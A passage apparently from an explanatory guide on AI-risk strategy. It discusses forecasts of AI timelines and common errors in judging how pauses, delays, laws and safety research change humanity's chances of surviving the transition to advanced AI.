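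MacAskill later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had changed his view on AI timelines. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

### Common mistakes

People can easily count the same benefit twice, once as delay and once as safety. Suppose a six-month pause raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point in the running example. The campaigners who won the pause and the researchers who worked during it might each claim that point, but the total gain is only 1 point. The pause alone would have lowered the chance of survival by 0.04 points, and the research would have come too late without it. A funder who supports both groups should estimate what happens with both, with each alone and with neither, instead of adding up their claims.

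Another mistake is to treat the most likely date as certain. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. By this forecast, a plan that works only if AI reaches that level in the next term has a 65% chance of failing. Uncertainty does not justify choosing a convenient date either. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he also warns against choosing the plan that would cause the least regret instead of the one that would do the most good.

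Finally, judging a project only by its effect on the date is a mistake. In the running example, a law that delayed AI by eight weeks would raise the chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points. If it also lowered the chance of broadly shared control by half a point, that would be as bad as lowering the chance of survival by almost 0.5 points, and the law would do more harm than good. Judging safety research only by its effect on the outcome is also a mistake. A technique that cut the transition risk by 0.1 points but made AI systems useful enough to bring launch forward by three weeks would slightly lower humanity's chance of survival.
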